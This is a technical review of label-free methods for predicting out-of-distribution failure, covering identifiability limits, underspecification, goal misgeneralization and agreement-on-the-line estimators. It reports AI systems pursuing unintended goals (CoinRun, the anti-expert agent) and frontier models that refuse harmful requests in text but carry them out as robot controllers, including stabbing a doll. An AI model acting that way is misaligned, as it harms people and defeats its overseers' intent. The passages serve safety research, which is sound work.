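# Label-free internal signals for predicting out-of-distribution failure

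## What is to be predicted, and from what information

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples set aside from the collection that supplied its training data. These inputs are *in-distribution* (ID), meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data. Once in use, the model also receives *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution, such as photographs from a camera that supplied no training images or kinds of requests absent from the training data. Some researchers try to predict how a model will behave on OOD inputs before anyone knows the correct answers.

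A *label* is the correct answer for an input, or a judgement of whether the model behaved correctly on it. Labels for OOD inputs are often missing because labelling takes time. A hospital can export thousands of scans in an afternoon, but a specialist may need months to read them. A *label-free signal* is a number that a developer can compute without labels for the OOD inputs, though the computation may use labels for ID data or for other models.

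A model's accuracy on held-out ID data is a poor predictor of its OOD accuracy, because models with the same ID score can behave very differently on OOD data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset of sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out ID pairs. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor), their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

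The training data do not determine how a model will behave out of distribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right, may learn to predict either correctness or what a human engineer would answer. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code that the engineer would misjudge. More ID labels of the same kind would fit both. Unlabelled OOD inputs are not enough in general either, because it is provably impossible to identify accuracy from them without assumptions about the shift. Every predictor in this field therefore relies on some regularity that held where people tested it.

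### Three levels of access

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such predictors, describes the usual task. A developer has a trained model, a labelled validation set from the training distribution and a set of unlabelled OOD inputs, and wants either an estimate of the model's accuracy on the OOD set or a score that rises and falls with that accuracy. In practice, developers may have more or less information than this.

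An **ID-only marker** is a signal computed from only the model and its ID data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines a marker as a function that takes the model's parameters and an ID dataset and returns one number indicative of OOD failure. ID accuracy meets this definition, though it often fails to distinguish between models. Other candidates are sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly), effective rank (a smooth count of the directions in use among the model's internal feature vectors), the geometry of class manifolds (the clouds of activation vectors that the model gives to the inputs of each class) and attention patterns on ID inputs. A developer can compute all of these before knowing anything about deployment. However, because the calculation uses no information about the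 shift, it gives the same number whether the model will face blurred images or data from a new country.

At this level, the developer also has **unlabelled OOD inputs** and can run the model on them. Most confidence methods are at this level. They use the probability that the model assigns to its own answers, for instance by comparing its average on OOD and ID inputs. Measures of how far the activations have moved from their ID range are also at this level. The rank of a model's features falls at this level or the previous one, depending on which inputs produced the features.

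Some methods use **other trained models or checkpoints** in addition to the information above. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so it needs at least a second model. *Checkpoints* are saved earlier states of a model. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own earlier checkpoint shows how its activations have drifted, which is one way to look for emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, as an outside reference. It argues that existing estimators, including agreement, take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift. That claim is too broad for agreement, which also uses a second model, but the concern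 is partly justified because two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) classify methods only by the OOD data they need. They put confidence and agreement under "performance prediction", and flatness, the opposite of sharpness, among the intrinsic properties that a developer can study without OOD data. Treating other models as a separate resource is useful because they are expensive, and the developer of a very large model may have no comparable second one. The levels also limit which results one can compare. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested measures that use only the original training distribution, and noted that a well-known confidence method differs from these measures in the information it uses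 and the quantity it estimates.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Most of this work predicts a fall in accuracy. A fall in accuracy or reward can come from a *capability failure*, where the model acts incompetently on OOD inputs, or from *goal misgeneralization*, where it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both kinds of failure in one agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully round the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Safety researchers single out the second kind of failure because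 the agent's competence helps to produce the bad outcome.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

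On the training levels, seeking the coin and running right earn the same reward, so no ID score could have separated the two. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved OOD behaviour. Without that change, the agent's OOD behaviour fit "go right" and "go to the wall" equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, so inspecting a single internal component can be misleading.

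To make "competent but wrong" precise, they used the "agents and devices" framework from earlier work by Laurent Orseau. Take a path $\tau$ that a policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) has produced, and compare two explanations of it. In the first, an agent is heading for some goal $R$, more or less reliably. In the second, a device is following a fixed table from what it sees to what it does, $d$, with no goal at all. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or all the tables with prior weights $\eta$:

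$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the OOD environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. The test used a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. In the table below, a smaller negative log means a more probable path.

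| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID: shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal: shortest route to the old square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incompetent: random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

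The measure separated the wrong-goal path from the incompetent one by a wide margin. But the researchers built these paths by rule, not with a trained network. Nobody ran the measure on the CoinRun agent, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The measure also gives the wrong-goal path and the fully successful one the same score, 0.9999. Telling those two apart requires the reward, which is a label.

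Later experiments use checks that take less work. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the true goal and a suspected proxy goal, in levels where the two diverge. If an agent does badly on the true goal but well on the proxy, incompetence alone does not explain the failure. The check works only if somebody has guessed the proxy.

Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour must fit some unintended goal, and the model must be capable of the intended one in the new setting, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning would bring out the intended behaviour. If an agent walks confidently to the wrong place because it cannot detect the coin, Langosco and colleagues would call this misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

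The difference matters for language models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models harmful instructions such as "put the can on the burner", where the can holds compressed air. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot, a setting that safety training hardly covers. Some of this gap came from misperception. One model, for example, took a baby doll for "a bag of pink food". But misperception doesn't explain the whole gap, because refusals stayed just as rare when the prompt listed the objects. On the physical robot, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll as a doll in three attempts and stabbed it anyway, though it had refused that request in every text sample. The burner runs are harder to classify. None of the 174 compliant runs mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability,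 though the same models cite these hazards when asked in text. Whether that is a failure of capability depends on the definition. The study is small, with one wording per task, but it shows that a single refusal rate can combine different kinds of failure.

If an agent fails by pursuing a wrong goal, predicting which goal it will pursue is sensible only if OOD behaviour is somewhat regular, as it is in simple mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offered trained agents pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training, and fitted one preference score per object. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

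### Scoring a predictor

A method that estimates a model's accuracy is easy to score once labels are available, because its error is the difference between the estimated and actual accuracy. If it estimates 80% and the model gets 70% right, the estimate is off by 10 percentage points.

Most signals are not accuracies, and an effective rank of 40 cannot be "off by" anything. Researchers therefore take many models, or many OOD datasets, and check whether the signal puts them in the right order. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

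$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by the signal and its rank by true accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, about 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if $\rho$ exceeds 0.7. They prefer it to $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line fits, because a few outliers can inflate $R^2$. In one of their cases $R^2$ was 0.912 and $\rho$ only 0.475. In another $R^2$ was 0.881 while $\rho$ was −0.911, a tight relationship that runs backwards.

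The third way suits a yes-or-no flag, such as "this model will misbehave on this request". It counts misses (failures without a flag) and false alarms (flags without a failure). Moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other, so papers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used the strength of an internal signal associated with refusal to detect unsafe tool calls by five open-weight language models, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

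That is well above chance, but its usefulness depends on how common failures are. For example, if 50 of 1,000 cases are failures, a flag that catches 80% of failures and goes off on 20% of harmless cases raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

A high rank correlation is even further from being a usable warning about one model. It provides no threshold for deciding whether a model is fit for use, since a signal can order 100 models perfectly when all of them are fit or when none is. It is also an average, so it can hide a large error on a single model. Suppose a signal ranks the worst of 100 models first and orders the other 99 correctly. A developer who picks the top-ranked model then gets the worst one, even though $\rho$ is still 0.94.

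The choice of models to compare also matters. A signal may separate good architectures from bad ones but fail to distinguish two versions of the same network. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) changed one training setting at a time and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted if in-distribution generalization would improve or worsen. Some measures did well on average, but every measure was wrong 100% of the time under at least one change of settings. Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, but a good average doesn't show a developer with one model to release that the measure will work for that model.

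Models that training rarely produces are the hardest to catch this way. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed. Exactly one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

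## Why accuracy cannot be inferred without assumptions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD inputs, however plentiful, are not enough by themselves to determine a model's OOD accuracy. A developer with unlimited data would know the joint distribution of ID inputs $x$ and labels $y$, $p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)$, and the distribution of OOD inputs, $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$, but not $p_{\text{OOD}}(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an OOD input. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, without further assumptions, OOD accuracy is identifiable if and only if the two known distributions leave a single possibility for $p_{\text{OOD}}(y\mid x)$, so inferring the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as inferring the correct labels.

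One direction of the proof is simple: if only one answer key fits what the developer knows, the developer can check the classifier against it. For the other direction, suppose that two answer keys fit everything the developer knows but differ on some OOD inputs. Suppose also that the classifier answers 0 where the first key makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 where the first key makes it less likely. The classifier is then more likely to be wrong on each of these inputs under the first key, so its total error is also higher under that key. But the developer has the same data in both cases, so any calculation from those data gives the same accuracy estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of the keys.

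So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the method they propose in the same paper, average thresholded confidence, which counts the inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

The proof uses a classifier chosen so that two possible labelings of the OOD data give different errors. Another classifier may have the same error under both, so a developer who assumes the wrong labeling can still estimate a particular network's error correctly. Without any assumptions, however, accuracy cannot be inferred for any classifier, because the OOD labels could match all of its predictions or none of them.

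### Identical observations, different error rates

Researchers often assume one of two kinds of shift. *Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs but leaves $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, the same. *Label shift* changes how common each label is but leaves $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each label, the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates label shift with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common but doesn't change the symptoms it causes.

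Suppose a clinic records only whether each patient has no cough (input A) or a cough (input B), and the label is 1 if the patient has an infection and 0 otherwise. In the training data, A and B are equally common, and the label is 1 for 20% of A and 80% of B. A second clinic has no test results yet, but 35% of its patients have no cough. The classifier always predicts 1, so its error rate is the share of patients whose label is 0.

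Under covariate shift, 80% of A patients and 20% of B patients still have label 0, so the error is

$$0.35\times 0.8+0.65\times 0.2=0.28+0.13=0.41.$$

Under label shift, the calculation starts from the labels. In the training data, A makes up 20% of the patients with label 1 and 80% of those with label 0, and these two shares carry over to the second clinic. If a share $q$ of its patients has label 1, then

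$$0.2\,q+0.8\,(1-q)=0.35, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=0.75,$$

and the error is 25%. The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 patients at the second clinic.

| Assumption | A, label 1 | A, label 0 | B, label 1 | B, label 0 | Error of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 70 | 280 | 520 | 130 | 41% |
| Label shift | 150 | 200 | 600 | 50 | 25% |

The second clinic can observe only the numbers of A and B patients, which are 350 and 650 in both rows. Recording more coughs would not help it choose between 41% and 25%.

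For realistic inputs, developers do the same calculation by reweighting the errors that a classifier $f$ makes on ID data:

$$\text{OOD error}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\,w\cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The weight $w$ is $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ under covariate shift and $p_{\text{OOD}}(y)/p_{\text{ID}}(y)$ under label shift. In the example, covariate shift gives every A patient a weight of 0.7 and every B patient 1.3. Label shift gives patients with label 1 a weight of 1.5 and those with label 0 a weight of 0.5.

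A more sensible classifier would answer 0 for A and 1 for B. Its error is 20% under both assumptions (70 + 130 patients in the first row, 150 + 50 in the second), so the choice of assumption doesn't matter here. Garg and colleagues work a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and conclude, too strongly, that the two errors differ for every classifier. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign, and with the right sign the two terms can cancel, as they do here. The theorem still holds because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

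### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

The most direct way round the theorem is an assumption about the shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), for instance, assumes label shift separately within each demographic group. A classifier's true-positive rate (TPR, how often it answers 1 when the label is 1) and false-positive rate (FPR, how often it answers 1 when the label is 0) then carry over to the new data, and its error within a group is

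$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the group with label 1 in the new data. Labelled ID data supply the two rates and unlabelled OOD data supply $\pi$, so the developer needs no new labels.

It is difficult to know whether such an assumption is true. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that nobody can test covariate shift directly from the observable data. The assumption also requires every kind of OOD input to occur in the ID data, since otherwise there are no ID examples to reweight. Label shift may not even change the distribution of inputs. If coughs were equally common among infected and uninfected patients, infections could double without changing the share of patients who cough. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) considers a broader family of shifts, in which inputs and labels may both change, and notes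 that several members of the family can fit equally well even with unlimited labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD inputs. A penalty can select one of them, but it adds no information about which is true.

Goals weaker than estimating accuracy also require assumptions. Some methods return a set of possible labels for each input, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), a useful guarantee for every class requires a restriction on $p_{\text{OOD}}(y\mid x)$ when there are no OOD labels. In another line of theory, which *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) continues, the learning algorithm may decline to give an answer when it cannot certify that its accuracy will carry over. This is safer than giving a bad estimate, but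 any certificate the algorithm does issue still depends on an assumption linking the OOD labels to the ID ones.

Other methods rely on an assumption about how networks learn. Ordinary training may never produce a classifier as contrived as the one in Garg and colleagues' proof. Perhaps trained networks tend to be less confident where they are wrong, or two networks trained separately tend to make different mistakes. If so, a developer can estimate accuracy from confidence or from disagreement without naming the type of shift. The assumption still restricts the OOD labels indirectly, because it excludes any shift under which the networks would confidently make the same mistakes.

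A developer can also assume that a relation found on other models or datasets will hold for the new case. Researchers measure a signal and the true accuracy where they have labels, fit a line, and use it to predict accuracy where they have none. ID-only markers need this kind of assumption because they contain no information about the shift. Garg and colleagues tested how well such a line transfers, using an estimator that subtracts the model's drop in confidence from its ID accuracy. On images of animal types absent from training, the estimator was off by 24 percentage points on average. They then fitted a line on shifted images of the types seen in training, where they had labels, and applied it to the new types. The average error fell to 13 points, which is still too large for most deployment decisions.

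### Underspecification

The theorem concerns missing information about the right answers. The training data may also fail to determine which rule the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out ID data. The 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained are an example, since they had equal ID scores but very different OOD scores.

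D'Amour and colleagues begin with a simple, standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=1.25$ with $D=1$ and $\beta=0.35$ with $D=10$ both give growth of 0.25 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the first case about 2% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second about 36%. The forecast depends on arbitrary details, such as the starting value for $D$ in the fitting procedure.

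Large networks with nearly the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy can differ much more in accuracy on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. ID accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the shifted images. The spread depended on the type of shift, and was only 0.3 points for brightened images. In a medical test, ten copies of a network that detected eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

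These networks are old, but the effect persists in language models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model using six seeds. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points in word error rate. On Common Voice, which was not part of the training data, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had scored best on the held-out recordings was the worst. All six started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The study focused on how unequally the model served different ethnic groups, and most of the variation in this inequality remained when dropout was switched off. A larger and more varied training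 set reduced that variation without removing it, but adding more data of the same kind, from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, increased it.

Models can also fail out of distribution because they rely on a spurious correlation that improves the ID score. D'Amour and colleagues call this *structural* failure and contrast it with underspecification. One classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information about the label, so the best possible model on ID data would use them. Retraining with a new seed would probably give a model with the same defect, and comparing the two might reveal nothing. When a procedure is underspecified, however, retraining can give a model that behaves differently, and a developer can see the difference on unlabelled inputs.

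### Which goal was learned, and which is right

The same ambiguity affects goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. If the training method may return any agent that is fully capable in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

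Training can fail to distinguish two goals even when they differ in some training environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, but the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner usually works too. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is elsewhere, and measure reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, and $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, then it can accept this mouse. For instance, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible reward, the mouse may learn either goal. This argument establishes only that both outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is.

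Garg and colleagues' argument also applies if the label records whether an action serves the intended goal. In CoinRun, the video game with the moved coin, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" give the same labels on every training level. An unlabelled new level with the coin halfway along shows that the two goals now require different actions, but not which goal the designers want.

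The right goal depends on what people want, so a person has to supply it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that CoinRun's designers had already specified the goal correctly in the reward.

For harder tasks, developers try to infer the intended reward from human demonstrations or from people's choices between behaviours. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that several reward functions can fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Suppose an action in training leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A reward of +10 for state 1 and −10 for state 2 averages to zero, as does a reward of zero for both, so data that depend only on the average cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the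 action always leads to state 1 after deployment, the first reward function values it at 10 and the second at 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of data sources, such data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the environment's dynamics have changed.

Which goal the model has learned is a separate question about the model itself. Garg and colleagues' theorem does not limit whether this can be answered, because it treats the model as known and only the labels as unknown. A developer can put the agent in a level where the coin has been moved and see it run past the coin, without needing any labels.

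Behaviour in the training environment alone may not be enough to predict what a system will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome and correctly predicts the effects of both on its usual patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper gives two internal models of the world that the AI could have, both of which fit all the observations so far. Under one, the second treatment works for four in five of the new patients and the first for one in five. Under the other, the first works for four in five and the second for two in five. An observer who has seen only the AI's past decisions and their results cannot tell which treatment it will choose for these patients, even knowing its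 exact goal. The paper also shows that in other cases past behaviour does rule out some choices.

Their limit applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Likewise, the impossibility result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers training strategies that depend only on what the agent does. A model's weights and activations are additional evidence, and none of these theorems rules out using them to find the learned goal. The developer would still have to compare that goal with the intended one.

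## Agreement between models

If two separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, they should agree less often as their accuracy falls. The simplest estimator uses the agreement rate on OOD inputs as the accuracy estimate, so if two models give the same answer on 80% of those inputs, their estimated accuracy is 80%. On the eight image shifts discussed below where agreement followed a regular pattern, this estimate was off by 3 to 9 percentage points on average. A better method uses the change in agreement between ID and OOD inputs.

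### Accuracy-on-the-line

In 2021, Miller, Taori and colleagues reported a pattern they called *accuracy-on-the-line*. On many standard benchmarks, plotting models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy gives points close to a straight line, whatever the models' architecture or training settings.

The line is straightest after a *probit transform*, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The transform of 84% is about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. Likewise, 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. With slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the relation is

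$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b.$$

This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' result with the 100 BERT copies, because the line describes models whose ID scores range widely. The relation fails on some benchmarks. On Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images, models with the same ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracies. Even where the line exists, a developer needs OOD labels to find $a$ and $b$.

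### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks, mostly of images, and plotted a point for each pair of networks, with the pair's ID agreement on one axis and its OOD agreement on the other. They observed three properties:

1. Where accuracy lies close to a line ($R^2$ of at least 0.95), agreement does too.
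2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where accuracy follows a line only weakly ($R^2$ of at most 0.75), the same is true of agreement.

For example, one experiment tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, on copies of those photographs with artificial fog. The accuracy line had slope 0.83 and intercept −0.23, and the agreement line had slope 0.87 and intercept −0.24. On Camelyon17, $R^2$ was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The two slopes differed by a statistically significant amount on one of the six shifts with strong lines in the main comparison.

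A linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not guarantee that agreement follows the same line. Random forests and linear classifiers trained on the same images had accuracies on the same line as the neural networks, but their agreement followed a different line. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match between the two lines was specific to neural networks, though later work also found it in some linear models.

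### Turning agreement into an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues propose two procedures. The simpler one, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID validation inputs and on the OOD inputs.
2. Apply the probit transform to both numbers and fit a line through the pairs by least squares, which gives $a$ and $b$.
3. Measure each model's ID accuracy on the labelled validation set, and use the line to convert it into an estimate of OOD accuracy.

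Suppose one pair of models agrees on 92% of ID inputs and 79.5% of OOD inputs, and another pair on 84% and 69.0%. After the transform, the ID values are 1.405 and 0.994, and the OOD values are 0.824 and 0.496. The slope is therefore

$$a=\frac{0.824-0.496}{1.405-0.994}\approx 0.8,$$

and the intercept is $0.496-0.8\times 0.994\approx -0.3$. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.282. The line gives $0.8\times 1.282-0.3\approx 0.725$, and converting back gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 76.6%.

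ALine-S uses a model's own OOD answers only to fit the common line, so two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate. The second procedure, ALine-D, also uses the OOD agreement of each particular pair. Let $u_i$ be the unknown transformed OOD accuracy of model $i$, $v_i$ its transformed ID accuracy, and $g_{ij}$ the transformed agreement between models $i$ and $j$. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, then

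$$\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)=g^{\text{OOD}}_{ij}+a\left(\tfrac12(v_i+v_j)-g^{\text{ID}}_{ij}\right).$$

This equation comes from averaging the accuracy equation over the two models and replacing $b$ with $g^{\text{OOD}}_{ij}-a\,g^{\text{ID}}_{ij}$, its value for a pair on the line. Each pair gives one equation, so three models are enough to solve for their three unknown accuracies. With more models, the procedure finds the best fit to all the equations.

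Suppose the 90% model in the example belongs to a group of three. The two pairs that include it each lie 0.05 below the fitted line, and the third pair lies 0.10 above. Solving the equations lowers the model's estimated transformed accuracy from 0.725 to $0.725-0.05-0.05-0.10=0.525$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70% instead of 76.6%. The estimate falls because this model's agreement with the others dropped more than the line predicted.

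The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, that Baek and colleagues reported for seven of their ten shifts. The last column is for the confidence method by Garg and colleagues.

| Shift | ALine-S | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected photographs) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected photographs) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
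| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Agreement did not follow a line in the last two rows of the table. Where it did, ALine-D's errors were mostly between 1 and 4 points, and below half a point on two shifts that the table omits. ALine-D was only slightly better than thresholded confidence on most of these shifts, but thresholded confidence did worse on models with low OOD accuracy.

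Before trusting an ALine estimate, a developer can plot agreement and check whether the points lie on a line, which requires no OOD labels. The confidence methods in the comparison offered no similar test.

The developer does not have to train many networks from scratch. Checkpoints from a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

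Baek and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from random weights, with many passes over the data. Developers now usually lightly fine-tune a pretrained foundation model, so the resulting copies may remain too similar. If the copies keep giving the same answers as OOD accuracy falls, the agreement line will be too high.

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies differ. They started the final layer (the "head", which turns features into answers) from different random weights, shuffled the order of the training data, or trained each copy on a different random 10% of the data. Only random heads reliably produced matching lines. With the other two, agreement stayed closer to its ID level, and the estimates were worse:

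| Source of variation | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subsets | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

These errors are percentages of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a model that scores 50% counts as an error of 10%. The image models were linear classifiers on the frozen features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. Their agreement followed the same line as their accuracy, so the match is not unique to deep networks trained end to end.

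On language tasks, a developer can also measure agreement between models fine-tuned from different base models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, and all fell on one accuracy line with a matching agreement line. With both random heads and several base models, ALine-D had errors of 3.6% on the Amazon and Reddit questions, compared with 7% to 35% for three confidence methods.

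Those results leave out shifts on which the agreement line had an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less. On the excluded shifts the method often failed badly, and a developer who didn't check $R^2$ would have had no warning. For ImageNet photographs with a glass-like blur, ALine-D was off by 74% and thresholded confidence by 16%.

The method was also unreliable for checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B without fine-tuning, where both accuracy and agreement had an $R^2$ of about 0.9. This limit matters because developers often prompt large language models without adding a new head whose starting weights they could vary.

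### Why the two lines match

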